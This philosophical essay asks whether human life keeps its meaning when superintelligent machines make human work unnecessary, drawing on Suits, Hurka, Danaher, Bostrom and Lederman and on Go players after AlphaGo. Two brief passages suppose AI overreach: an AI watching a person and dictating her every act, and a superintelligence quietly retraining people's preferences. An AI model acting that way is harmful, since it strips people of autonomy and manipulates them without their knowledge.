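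Suits concluded that playing games would be the one indispensable activity in an ideal life. Few readers will accept the step in his argument that removes friendship. Wolf's brother would want to see her whether or not either of them had anything to strive for. But the examples of the carpenter and the scientist don't depend on that step, and they show that a world without necessary work could still contain difficult work.

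The Grasshopper ends by doubting his own utopia. Skepticus remarks that not everyone likes games and that people want a purpose. The Grasshopper then has a vision in which the citizens decide that if their lives were merely games, they were "scarcely worth living", and undo the automated world until their tasks are necessary for survival again. The vision explains a dream that has troubled him throughout the book, in which he tells carpenters and politicians that they are really playing an ancient game whose rules they have forgotten, and each person he convinces vanishes. Machines could spare people this discovery by letting them believe their work was needed, but Nozick objected to that kind of deception.

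Kontos finds it problematic that Suits makes the return to ordinary life inevitable. The limited evidence available comes from people who could still be useful if they chose. In a 2016 talk on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher cited economists who found that as young American men worked less and played more video games, the share of young adults calling themselves happy rose from the low to the high 80s per cent. But being happy differs from believing that one's life is worth living, and these men lived among people who still had jobs to do. A reader of Lederman's essay thought that only sheltered academics could live on projects that nobody needs. Lederman replied that academics are unusually bad at this because they love their jobs, and that he enjoys rock climbing without being much good at it.

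### Why difficulty might be enough

Hurka asked why skill in games is good, given that their goals are trivial. He answered that the rules of a good game make success difficult, and that difficult activities are good in themselves. The rules of rock, paper, scissors make winning harder by not letting players wait to see each other's hands, but the game is still not hard, so playing it has little value.

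Bradford measures difficulty by effort, whereas Hurka thinks it comes mostly from complexity. He offers a deliberately artificial model in which every goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus another unit for each goal she achieved as a means to it. A golfer might win a hole by reaching the green in two strokes and then sinking her putt. She reaches the green by hitting a long drive and an accurate second shot, and she sinks the putt by reading the slope and judging the pace. These last four achievements are worth one unit each. Reaching the green and sinking the putt are worth three each, and winning the hole is worth seven, because all six others led to it. The total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17, compared with 7 for seven unconnected achievements. If her opponent ties the hole with a lucky chip, she loses the seven units for winning and keeps ten. Hurka accepts this because he thinks success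 matters as well as skill.

These sums come out the same whatever the final goal is, and whether or not a machine could have put the ball in the hole. Hurka also counts the amateur's attitude to the game as a separate good, because he thinks it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. Most players like golf partly because it is hard, while a golfer who plays only for money accepts the rules because he has to. In a post-instrumental world nobody would need the prize money, so everyone would be an amateur in this sense.

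Hurka nevertheless ranks games below some other achievements. He thinks a campaign that frees a nation from oppression has better results than an equally complex victory in a chess tournament, and is also a better achievement because its goal was good and it succeeded. For the same reason, he thinks we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. Parfit similarly claimed that a man who spends his life trying to preserve Venice has a better life if the city survives because of him than if it sinks after his death.

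People in Suits's utopia could follow every procedure that farmers and doctors follow today, but if anyone could produce food or cure a disease by pushing a button, they would not be the reason that anybody was fed or cured. Hurka therefore thinks that even a perfect utopia would lack an important good, but he doesn't conclude that it would be worse than our world. G. E. Moore observed that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, although such compassion is a great good. Hurka thinks the difficult achievements still open to people could help make utopia better on balance than any world in which work is useful. In a New Statesman article, Hurka (2019) also lists pleasure, understanding and love as human goods alongside achievement. He accepts a version of step 2 but gives no support to step 3.

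### Danaher's utopia of games

Danaher is more enthusiastic about games. *Building a Postwork Utopia* (Danaher, 2017) starts with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a life gains meaning when a person's own actions help to bring about what is good, true or beautiful. Danaher fears that automation will break the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, and he proposes games as a replacement. He developed the idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He borrows Hurka's account of why complexity is valuable and adds that designers can make games more intricate than any problem we happen to face in the world.

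He answers Hurka's ranking by arguing that trying to help others and to find the truth only makes sense in an imperfect world, where people suffer and don't yet know the truth. In a world without suffering or ignorance, only the goods of process would remain, and he asks what such a world could be if not a utopia. This is a good reason not to blame utopia for having no one to rescue. But it only explains why the good of rescuing people would disappear, and rescuing them was still worth something while they needed it. Moore's remark about compassion is a better guide, since it allows us to want the pain gone and still admit that something good would be lost with it.

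The virtual form of the proposal uses another idea from Nozick. Because people disagree about which world would be best, he suggested a framework, which Danaher calls a meta-utopia, that lets everyone create and join the worlds they prefer. Danaher thinks virtual reality could provide such a framework, though he concedes that Nozick, who invented the experience machine, would be unlikely to agree. As an example of the attraction, Danaher describes Danny Izquierdo, a graduate in his early twenties from Maryland who preferred video games to the odd jobs he had tried because he knew that a few hours' effort in a game would earn a reward.

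Games lose less than most activities when they become virtual, and much less than a hospital would. Getting the ball in the hole is useful only within golf, so it hardly matters whether the ball is plastic or data, provided that the player knows which it is and really makes the shots. In the same talk Danaher said that he did not necessarily agree with his own argument. He liked to think he contributed something to the real world, and he thought virtual worlds could survive only if real institutions were stable. A superintelligence could keep the institutions stable, but it could not satisfy his wish to contribute, which is close to Hurka's point about farming and medicine.

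### Bostrom's answers

Bostrom treats games as one answer among several. Astral Codex Ten orders the answers in *Deep Utopia* by how much a person requires of a good life, starting with permanent bliss for those who require nothing else.

| What the person insists on | What Bostrom offers |
|---|---|
| Something other than artificial bliss | Great art and the truths of science, with a mind improved enough to appreciate them |
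| A value that repetition does not use up | Small daily pleasures, such as a cup of tea |
| Effort, excitement and the chance of failure | Sports, games and feats such as climbing Everest |
| Making a difference to somebody | A purpose that another person provides |
| Making a difference that nobody contrived for her sake | Religious ritual, or carrying out an ancestor's wishes |

Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* adds that people might try to make the universe more interesting, honour the traditions of their elders, seek enchantment or orient themselves towards the good. It uses the term "gift of purpose" for the purpose you get when a friend needs something from you personally.

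Such a gift of purpose can be contrived. Bostrom imagines somebody who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The climb would then matter to someone, and the person who made the pledge would have done some good by giving the friend a purpose. Astral Codex Ten finds this a little gimmicky, and the friend could seemingly just ask for the pledge to be withdrawn. A World Cup is a more natural case. Supporters who have followed a team since childhood want its players to win, and a machine can't do that for them. Similarly, a robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for a believer, and if a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, only they can do so. People could therefore still be needed in a post-instrumental world.

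These purposes exist only as long as people care who does a thing, not just whether it gets done. Astral Codex Ten raises a particular concern about religion. If a superintelligence worked out which religion was true and exactly what each act of worship achieved, going to church might mean no more than paying taxes. Someone who thinks the point of worship is to love God would be less troubled by this than someone who needs the mystery.

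### Amundsen, Scott and the skiers who followed

Lederman thinks "games" is a misleading name and prefers "artificial projects", because Suits's idea covers things that nobody would call a game. His examples include learning a piano piece, training for a marathon, and Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions to the South Pole.

The polar expeditions fit Suits's definition of a game badly. Reaching the Pole was optional, but Suits requires optional obstacles, which players keep although they could avoid them. Scott brought motor sledges, and when they failed, he and his men hauled the loads themselves, like the farmer who would rather have had a harvester. Amundsen used dogs and skis because they worked. When better machines became available, he used those, trying to reach the North Pole by plane in 1925 and flying over it in an airship in 1926. Either man would probably have accepted a reliable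 aircraft in 1911.

Tourists now fly to within one degree of latitude of the South Pole and ski the rest, which Lederman calls skiing "the last degree". They could fly the whole way and prefer not to, so their journey is clearly a game in Suits's sense. They cross the same ice as Amundsen and Scott, and some may be just as cold, but whether a journey is a game depends on whether the traveller would take an easier way if she had one.

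The biologist would have taken an easier way if there had been one, because she wanted to know why the cells stopped dividing and wanted patients to have the treatment. Her fifteen years of work were therefore not a game. She can now make a game of the same question by refusing to look at the answer, but that is a new project with the old methods, and it lacks Alquist's "something good in service". A mathematician who mainly wants to understand a theorem may lose less, because even before the machines she preferred working through a proof to the easier way of being told that one existed.

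### Obstacles that anyone could remove

A climber in a post-instrumental world would know that a machine could put her on the summit of Everest whenever she liked, or make her strong enough to run up it, so she might find it hard to take the ice and the altitude seriously. Bostrom replies that helicopters can already take people to the top, and that everyone knows this would be cheating. The climber wants to have climbed the mountain, and no machine can do that for her. The same goes for running a marathon or learning a sonata by practice.

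The reply is weaker when a person also wants the result for its own sake. The utopian carpenter wants a house as well as the carpentry. When rain comes through the half-built roof, a machine could finish the job by evening, so his only reason to continue by hand is the pleasure or value of the work. Some people already do this when they bake bread next door to a good bakery, though probably few would continue if the bread went wrong every day for a year.

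For some climbers, the risk of death is part of what makes a climb serious, and a machine that would always catch them removes that risk. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the machines, where a fall can kill. People would enter them so that they couldn't use the machines' help. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen when someone there falls into a crevasse and shouts that she regrets her choice. If the machines rescue her, she was never really at risk. If they don't, a supposedly generous superintelligence lets her die for a game she no longer wants to play. Allowing the rescue seems clearly better, and the other climbers would lose little. Mountaineers today carry radios and accept rescue when they can get it, and their climbs are still hard.

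Superintelligence could also spoil a sport by predicting its results. Suppose scientists could read a weightlifter's limits from her genes and had worked out her best training programme. Astral Codex Ten points out that a computer could then predict exactly what she would lift in two years, and doubts that weightlifting would still be much of a sport. It would certainly be duller to watch. But most people who enter a marathon already know that they won't win, and on Hurka's theory a forecast does not make their training any less difficult. They would lose the chance of surprising themselves, which matters a lot to a beginner and less to someone who has been running for twenty years.

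Lederman thinks the work of becoming a particular person, with her own kind of patience, humour and taste, would be a real purpose and not an artificial one. He says no machine can do this for anyone. That is less certain if human nature becomes malleable, as Bostrom assumes, because a pill might then give an impatient man the patience he had spent ten years trying to acquire. He would still have to decide what sort of man to be, but making the change would no longer take him any work.

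### Play, achievement and trivial goals

Tasioulas's half of *Games and the Good* disputes the premise that achievement is what makes games good, arguing that the primary good in playing a game is play itself. Ober and Tasioulas give the example of factory workers who kick a football about in their lunch break, mostly for fun rather than athletic achievement. If Tasioulas is right, games are quite safe from superintelligence, since it would not make a kick-about less fun. But they are then a poor replacement for work. The factory workers already had football in addition to whatever they achieved in the factory, and a longer lunch break would give them more play without replacing that achievement.

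*Games and the Good Life* defends a view on which games offer both play and achievement. This seems right, because games differ so much. A chess player who spends six hours defending a bad position is probably not having much fun, and a child playing tag is not achieving much. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen emphasises another good, the aesthetic experience of one's own activity as graceful or harmonious, though Hurka suspects that Nguyen overstates its importance. On any of these views, games would keep some of their value after superintelligence. How well they could replace work depends on how much of that value is achievement.

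Their second objection is that achievement needs a worthwhile goal. Tasioulas (2024) defines achievement as using our powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end, and getting a ball into a hole has little worth as an end. Being good at golf or table tennis therefore could not replace, for most people, what a nurse or a plumber gets from work. As evidence, Ober and Tasioulas cite what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", well-paid office jobs that many people find unfulfilling because they are pointless, even when the tasks are difficult.

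The comparison with pointless jobs is less damaging than it looks. Office workers do not choose their tasks for the difficulty and would skip them if they could, so they lack the attitude that Suits thought essential to a game. Their unhappiness shows that people dislike pointless difficulty when others impose it, whereas golfers choose it and even pay for it. The comparison between golf and nursing is harder to answer. Hurka agrees that nursing is the better achievement, and Danaher replies that nobody would need nurses.

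Many chosen projects would also have results worth having. The utopian scientist who works through an already solved problem comes to understand it, and if understanding is good in itself, his goal was not trivial. The same is true of someone who learns Italian to read Dante without a machine's help. Suits's comparison with crosswords leaves this out, since hardly anyone cares about the answer to a clue the next day. Such goals avoid much of the objection about trivial ends, although they mainly benefit the person who pursues them.

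In *All Play and No Work?*, O'Brien rejects Suits's and Danaher's retreat to games, and fears that more efficient machines might make human research and art pointless. Someone who agreed with Suits could answer that inefficiency is no objection to a game, since people play golf even though carrying the ball to the hole would be quicker. But this defends research only if researchers are willing to treat it as a game, and those who want the truth from any source, as the biologist did, are not. For them, O'Brien seems to be right that a better machine takes away the point of the effort, even though they could still do the research.

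Lederman agrees that artificial projects could be the main source of purpose in people's lives, and he hopes that future people will come to value "the sport of understanding with our own brains". But he thinks philosophy aims at the truth as much as physics does, and his parents taught him to be proud of meeting real needs. He says a life of family, art and games might be wonderful, but neither he nor his parents would know how to be proud of it.

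## The view that the loss is real but outweighed

Lederman thinks a world of family, art and games could be far better than ours, even though people would lose service, the work that meets other people's needs. Danaher, Knell and Rüther, and the heads of two AI companies reach similar conclusions for different reasons.

### Service, bad jobs and grief

To show that the gains could outweigh the loss of service, Lederman begins with how bad most work is. In May 2021 Luo Huazhang, a 31-year-old former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice". Unable to find a job that left him time for himself, he had quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and started reading philosophy and doing as he pleased. Many overworked young Chinese people liked the idea. That year, an American internet forum calling for unemployment for everyone, not only the rich, became popular with people leaving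 their jobs.

These stories show that some people hate their jobs, but not how many. They also don't count against the value of service, since on Lederman's view a factory worker who hates his job still benefits somewhat from making things that others need. A pessimist can answer that bad jobs should be replaced with better ones. Life without needed work compares well with life in a Sichuan factory, but it is harder to say that it would be better than life in a world with short hours and decent employers, where people still needed each other.

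Lederman accuses people who mourn the end of disease of narcissism. That is a remark about their motives, but there is a good point about value behind it. Anyone who counts the loss of service must also count the end of the need that made it possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illness makes a patient's life 10 points worse before a nurse relieves it, and that nursing him adds 2 points to her life. Abolishing the illness would take away her 2 points and spare him the loss of 10, a net gain of 8. But suppose a man needs a lift to the station, that having to ask makes his life half a point worse, and that driving him adds 2 points to his neighbour's. A machine that drove him instead would leave the two of them 1.5 points worse off in total.

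Lederman's argument is convincing about disease and hunger but much less so about small needs, as he partly concedes in his reply to Bostrom about parents. Pessimists would have a stronger case if they defended the value of everyday favours rather than heroism.

Lederman looked for something that resembled his own sense of loss and thought first of William Shanks, a British mathematician who calculated π to 707 digits by hand in 1873, making a mistake at the 527th. Shanks then spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the primes up to 110,000. By the 1940s a machine could produce the table in a day. Lederman feels sad for Shanks but does not grieve for calculation by hand. He thinks the decline of handwriting is a closer comparison, because people's handwriting was part of their style.

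The closest comparison Lederman found was the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. Villagers there once depended on chestnuts for food, and they have separate words for chestnuts that have been boiled, dried, or dried and then boiled. Above the village of Sellero, every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people drive up too fast to name the places, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. The old people are sorry to see all this go, but he does not hear them wishing to return to a time when they could not be sure of a meal.

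He concludes that people can reasonably grieve for something even when they know its loss is good on balance, and he thinks his own grief over the loss of needed work is of this kind. He told one reader that many people's hostility to a post-instrumental world is personal grief, not a well-founded belief that such a world would be worse. This may be true of many pessimists, but it does not show that they are wrong, because people also grieve for losses that have left them worse off. Only comparing the losses with the gains can settle the matter.

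Lederman expects the gains to include the love of family and friends, better works of art than anyone has yet made, and journeys to Mars. But people already have love, so only more of it can make up for lost service. There probably would be more, since parents who now work late would be at home and fewer people would lose someone they love to disease. The end of disease and hunger would be an enormous gain by itself.

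A pessimist could resist this conclusion only by giving service very great weight, perhaps the lexical priority that Parfit considered for the best things in life, which would rank it above any amount of lesser goods. Such weight is much less plausible for service than for great discoveries. A doctor treats people because their health matters, and if treating them mattered more than any amount of health, it would be better for people to keep falling ill so that doctors could cure them.

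### Danaher's case against jobs

Danaher thinks that work is bad for most people most of the time. In *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he defines work as activity done for economic reward or in the hope of it, so a nurse's shift counts but looking after one's own mother does not. He argues that labour markets in most developed countries have settled into a pattern that is very bad for many workers and is getting worse, though he does not claim that work has to be bad. Employers and workers each do what is sensible for them individually, but the result is bad for most workers, and none of them can change it alone.

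Danaher's first complaint is about the power of employers. They search low-paid workers' bags, test them for drugs and change their shifts at short notice, and the insurance company Aetna paid staff a bonus for proving that they slept at least eight hours a night. Danaher, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, holds that such power makes a worker less free even if her employer never uses it, because she has to keep him happy. Companies have also outsourced jobs such as security and accounting, often leaving the people who do them with short contracts and few benefits. Work also takes over people's minds outside working hours, so some run marathons or raise money for charity partly to impress employers.

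Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) discusses people who love their jobs. Other opponents of work usually say these people suffer from false consciousness, meaning they have absorbed an ideology that hides how bad their work is. Danaher prefers to take them at their word. He argues that they have good jobs within a bad system, and that a life free from the need to earn would be better even than theirs. Without this second claim, he admits, the natural response to bad work might be to slow automation and reform work from within.

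The evidence does not support a general judgment for or against jobs. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a Brookings Institution paper, reviews the research and concludes that the relationship between work and meaning is far less clear than people commonly suppose and varies greatly among workers and over time.

Even if Danaher is right about jobs, most of his complaints are about depending on a wage. A nurse with a generous basic income would not have to please a bad employer, and her patients would still need her. He therefore makes a good case for a post-scarcity world, where nobody has to earn a living, but gives little reason to want a post-instrumental one, where nobody is needed. Danaher himself expects that machines able to do away with unpleasant jobs would also displace people from scientific discovery and charitable work, or make these so easy that people's part in them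 counted for less. He calls this a paradox, because the automation that would free people from work might also spoil what they hoped to do with their freedom. He once proposed that people merge with machines to keep up with them. He came to doubt this, partly because people who could compete with machines might end up back at work, and he turned to games instead.

### Meaning without wages or games

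Knell and Rüther, in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, agree with Danaher that the end of wage work would create an "achievement gap", the loss people suffer when machines take over tasks in which they could have achieved something. They reject the reply that meaning depends on trying to do good rather than on succeeding, because they think an intention can give a life meaning only if the person could realistically expect to carry it out. Someone who knows that machines do all the work cannot rationally set out to contribute by working, so there would also be a "striving gap".

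Knell and Rüther do not think games would close either gap. If the gods had told Sisyphus that his stone would roll back a million times and then stay at the top, he would have had an achievable goal and an enormous artificial obstacle, but they doubt that his task would have been meaningful. The example is a little unfair to games, because Suits requires players to accept the obstacles voluntarily and Hurka would find little value in a task so simple. It still shows that an obstacle and an attainable goal are not enough to make an activity meaningful.

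Knell and Rüther think machines without consciousness or empathy could not adequately replace people in nursing, childcare, therapy and teaching. A rich, automated society could afford much more of this work than today's, and they propose sharing it out so that everyone who wanted a part-time job in it had one. People could spend the rest of their time studying a science, reading great novels or listening closely to music. Wolf holds that such appreciation does not give life meaning unless a person does something more active. Knell and Rüther reply that understanding a theory or a symphony can take considerable effort. They also suspect that modern Western culture, under the influence of Protestant ethics, overvalues striving, and suggest looking again at Aristotle's ideal of a contemplative life.

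The first part of the proposal fits the machines Knell and Rüther discuss, which do particular tasks faster and more reliably than people, better than it fits superintelligence. A machine might be a better nurse than a person without feeling anything. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that when his sister had medical problems during a pregnancy, she found that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her. He runs the company that makes Claude, and this is one family's story, but many patients would plausibly feel the same about a much better machine. Some would still want a human at the bedside, so some of the work would remain for people.

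The second part would survive superintelligence much better, since people would have more science and art to appreciate and an excellent teacher to help them. Knell and Rüther admit that people with little gift for caring and little interest in science or art would find less meaning than others. They also leave open whether appreciating what others have made gives a life as much meaning as making something.

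### Hunter-gatherers, farmers and fake jobs

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), supports his comparison with hunter-gatherers by pointing out that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. He enjoys trying to cycle up a mountain faster, even though someone else is much better at it, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes a similar comparison in *The Gentle Singularity*. He says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games, since we have plenty of food. He hopes the jobs of the distant future will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important and satisfying to the people who do them.

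Both men sell AI and so have an interest in reassuring people about it, but they are right that people who live before a great change are bad at guessing how life after it will feel. The farmer's mistake, however, would be about what other people need. He would see no use in an electrician who maintains a hospital's power supply until somebody explained what hospitals do. In a post-instrumental world, nobody could give such an explanation, because no one would need human work.

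Amodei gives evidence against his own analogy. About 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and now only a few per cent do. Farm workers could move to factories because the new machines replaced only a small part of what people can do. But he expects AI to be a "general labor substitute for humans", which will also be good at whatever new jobs appear.

Some economists reply that people could still earn a living through comparative advantage, by specialising in the tasks at which machines are least superior. Amodei thinks this would fail if machines were thousands of times more productive, because even the small costs of dealing with a person could then exceed the value of anything that person had to offer. He is writing about wages, but the point applies equally to being needed.

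The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect that people will be content, but little reason to expect that they will be needed. Futurism's *Altman Reality* reports that Altman is "so willing to bet on human drives being what they are" and thinks people will find plenty to do. They probably will, and they may feel that those things are important, but the feeling would not show that they are, since Taylor's Sisyphus felt the same about rolling stones once the gods had made him love it.

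Amodei thinks that finding purpose is a matter of attitude, and that society has to break the link between producing economic value and having self-worth. A change of attitude might well preserve people's self-worth, but it would not make anyone need them. Amodei also thinks that contentment is not enough. He worries that an AI system might watch everything a person did and tell her what to do and say at every moment, leaving her with a "good" life but without freedom or pride in what she had accomplished.

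### Losses that people have stopped feeling

People in a post-instrumental world may be happy without needed work only because they have forgotten, or never knew, what they are missing. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has it because the alternatives are out of reach. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he cannot get are sour. An outsider may see a loss that those who have adapted cannot. Lederman gives an example from Edith Wharton's novel *The Age of Innocence*. Thirty years after giving up the woman he loved, Newland Archer wonders whether his son's generation can love as he did when they are always so sure of getting what they want.

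Archer may be right, but he has adapted too. A man who has renounced the love of his life has a motive to believe that renunciation deepened his love. People who have always had to work also have a motive to believe that necessary work is noble. Danaher complains that people now spend so much of their lives proving their productivity that they have no chance even to imagine a world without work. The outsider's grief is therefore no more reliable than the insider's contentment, and we need other evidence to tell a loss of value from a change of taste.

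People who have lived in both worlds are one source of evidence. The old people of Val Camonica have, and they would not go back. They are comparing a life with dialect and hunger to one with shops and enough food, so their answer shows only that life has improved overall. To find out whether losing the dialect was a loss, one would have to ask whether they would have kept it if they had always had enough to eat, and many of them surely would have. With superintelligence, this kind of evidence would last only one generation, because after that nobody would remember being needed.

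People's behaviour when the old option returns is also evidence of whether their tastes have changed. A fox that eats the grapes as soon as someone hands them down never really thought they were sour. Suppose a machine broke down in a post-instrumental world. If contented people rushed to help and talked about it for years afterwards, their contentment would look more like resignation than a change of taste. If they waited for the repair and went back to their gardens, their tastes would seem to have changed.

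This test is less reliable for things that people can only do together. Lederman says that older people in Sellero miss the gossip at the public fountains where they used to wash their clothes. They could still meet there, but they used to meet because everybody had to come. Similarly, a child who learned the dialect today would have hardly anyone her own age to speak it with. The young may well have lost something they would value, even though none of them goes looking for it.

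The critic should also be able to say what has been lost without relying on his own upbringing. It is hard to say what the world lost when people stopped calculating reciprocals by hand. But someone who has never heard the dialect can see that having a name for every stretch of a path preserves knowledge of the place. A contented person in a post-instrumental world could also understand why a nurse was glad that her patients relied on her, so by this standard the end of service is a real loss. Lederman's belief that he could not be proud of a life of games looks more like a matter of taste, since he explains it by his upbringing.

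Finally, it matters how people acquired their new preferences. A woman who stopped caring about being needed because she found she preferred gardening could learn how the change happened and go on gardening. If a machine had quietly trained the wish to be needed out of her, she might well be angry to find out. This would matter more after superintelligence than it did in Val Camonica, because nobody set out to make the young villagers stop caring about the dialect, whereas a superintelligence could change people's tastes on purpose.

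The problem of adaptation is most serious for Altman, because he appeals to how future people will feel about their jobs. Lederman already counts the end of service as a loss, so he can grant that people who have adapted won't miss everything they have lost. Adaptation also doesn't undermine all of the gain he weighs against that loss, since a child who grows up instead of dying of malaria is better off whatever people have come to want.

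## Does being surpassed by a machine lower the value of a human feat?

Professional Go players learned the game when the strongest players were people, and for the past ten years they have known that a machine would beat them. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround the most territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019 at 36, with 18 international and 32 domestic titles, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He told a news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". CNN (2019) reported that he attributed his one win against AlphaGo to a probable bug in the program.

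Karlan notes that Lee may have had other reasons to leave, including a political one. But many people shared the feeling, and Karlan tries to work out what it could be about.

### The greatest of all time

Karlan thinks the most natural reading of the worry is that being the greatest of all time at something has special value, and that since AlphaGo no human can be the greatest of all time at Go. He gives two cases to show that this value is small. If there were only five Go players in the universe, all of them poor, one would be the greatest of all time, but that would hardly be worth anything. If two superb players met again and again and one always won by the slimmest margin, the winner's achievement might be slightly more valuable, but nearly all the value would lie in the games they played.

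The five poor players show only that being the best is worth little when the play is bad. It might still add a lot to excellent play, just as being first to a discovery might add value only when the truth discovered matters. But the example of the two superb players counts against this, because it is hard to believe that the winner's career was worth much more than the loser's. Only one living person in each field can be the greatest, and Lee himself may not have been in 2016, since a reader commenting on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* points out that a ratings site placed him fourth that January. Losing this good could therefore hardly make human life in general much less valuable, though it could discourage the many people who train in the hope of it.

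Karlan also argues that machines don't belong in the ranking. A fighter jet could beat Usain Bolt over 400 metres, but nobody thinks less of Bolt's running because of that. Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything when it plays, and so thinks it lowers the best human player's standing no more than the jet lowers Bolt's.

One could reply that people have always known that horses outrun them, but until recently could believe that nothing reasoned better than they did. Karlan responds that perfectionists care about the capacities essential to human beings, whether or not anything else has them. If we discovered an alien species that could exercise its will just as we do, we would have no less reason to perfect our own. This is a convincing answer to anyone who values human reason for being unique. But Karlan's aliens are only our equals, and he doesn't imagine them doing anything for us.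 If they had already finished our science and sent us the results, it would still be good for us to develop our reason, but there would be much less for us to do with it.

### A race and a cure

The sprint is an easy case because nobody needs Bolt to reach the finishing line. If he were running to fetch a doctor, it would be wrong to insist on running when a jet was available. Finding a cure is like fetching the doctor, because patients want the cure and care little who finds it. Writing a novel is partly like it, since readers want a good book, though many also care who wrote it. The jet example therefore supports only the conclusion that being surpassed does not lower the value of a feat people perform for its own sake. When people also value a feat for its product, the effort can keep its value while the product loses some, because a better one is available.

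Karlan recognises that Go also has a product, the game records that players study for their strategy and beauty. Until 2016 the records of the best human games were the best evidence of how to play, and a strong player could add to that knowledge. *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* ("I too lost my job to AI"; Yeon, 2026) reports from an August 2026 interview that Lee had expected to advance the technique of Go or show others the way, and so inspire people. Once players had to understand AI and follow it, he could no longer do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He had learned Go as an art, which he believed should have no right answers, and now players studied with the answer sheet in front of them.

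Other players felt the same. *Post AI Go* (2020) quotes the Go player Hajin Lee, who wrote that people used to compare a Go player's life to that of a philosopher, artist or monk, but that players felt "an enormous sense of loss" when they realised that the best way to reach the highest level was to buy more powerful processors.

On this account, Lee Sedol lost the same thing as the biologist, and Karlan's arguments about rankings do not address that loss. He had wanted to contribute to a shared body of knowledge, and a machine made his contributions unnecessary. But he does not regret the match. He told Yeon that he would of course play AlphaGo again, since it was an honour to be the first, and that he wished he had prepared better.

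### Whether machine help makes feats too easy

On Karlan's second reading, which he admits is some way from Lee's own words, help from machines will make feats too easy. On Bradford's theory, which ties the value of an achievement to its difficulty, that would be a loss. If anyone could memorise a program's moves, a standard of play that used to take many years might become easy to reach.

Karlan answers that most human skills are nowhere near the limit of what people can physically do. Players who reach the old standard sooner will go on to a higher one. The gymnastic vaults of the 1940s look childish now, but nobody thinks gymnasts have an easier life today. If a form of competition grows stale, people can move to a similar one, as chess players did when they took up faster games.

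In contests the reply would work even at the ceiling, because if the same program trains both players, each is as hard for the other to beat as before. It works less well outside contests, because it assumes that people get help while they train and then perform alone. A Go tournament can require players to compete alone, but Patel, the novelist whose machine plots and drafts for her, gets help with the writing itself. Her next novel will be harder to write only if she chooses to do more of it herself.

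Even Go players find it hard to keep training and performance separate. Vazquez Nunez, who has taught at a Go school, reports in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* (2026) that students would start a normal game, get stuck on a difficult or annoying move and look at the AI. They cheated mostly out of idle curiosity and laziness, not to win. According to a comment under the post, chess websites detect cheating automatically and punish it, while Go servers rarely do.

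Karlan also argues that easy feats can be achievements. He imagines a violinist who comes into existence in a swamp with a virtuoso's skill and three seconds later plays a very difficult Paganini concerto without a mistake. This example is weaker than Hirji's, in which the violinist's ease came from months of practice. The swamp violinist's performance would be wonderful to hear, but it is hard to see what he has achieved, since he did nothing to acquire the skill. Someone who could play well only because a machine had installed the ability would be in much the same position.

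### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess has had the most time to decline, because computers have been able to beat the best players since the late 1990s. Yet Karlan reports that chess was more popular than ever, judging by registrations on the largest chess website. Grandmasters still competed for large cash prizes, and they had adopted new openings from the machines, which made the game more complicated. His popularity figures date from 2020, when lockdowns sent people to online pastimes of all kinds. But Vazquez Nunez, writing in 2026, also describes human chess as flourishing in the internet era, while no more than a few hundred people at a time follow the yearly computer championship. Since computers play better chess, the audience must want something else, which Vazquez Nunez thinks is human drama.

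Spectators' tastes are good evidence that people will keep paying human players, and so that the chance to compete will survive. They are only indirect evidence about final value, since people also watch many things of little value.

Go gives better evidence about the players themselves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one they had KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, choose a move in the same position, and compared the two moves' chances of winning. If the program's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the human's 52 per cent, the human move was 3 points worse and scored 97 out of 100. The scores improved comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo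 beat Lee and strong programs became available.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before the machines arrived, these novel moves were worse on average than other moves. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of winning chance, relative to an ordinary move before the machines and adjusted for the player and the stage of the game.

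| Kind of move | Before superhuman AI | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.6 points is small for one move, but each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so the gains add up. Players also left known lines of play earlier, and doing so no longer put them at much of a disadvantage.

Memorising the machines' moves cannot fully explain why players improved. Shin and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of all human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the quality of the other moves rose too. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a position that no player could have prepared, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the machine's line. Since every professional faced the machines at about the same time, there was no comparison group, and Shin and colleagues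 leave open whether the machines caused the improvement. But quality had been flat for 66 years, so the timing would be a remarkable coincidence if they had not.

This is good support for Karlan's claim about ceilings, since even the best players in the world evidently had room to improve. But the study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned most there, and professional games often run past 200 moves. One commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* claims that play after move 60 has not improved at all. If so, professionals have improved their openings but not their play in the fights that decide most games.

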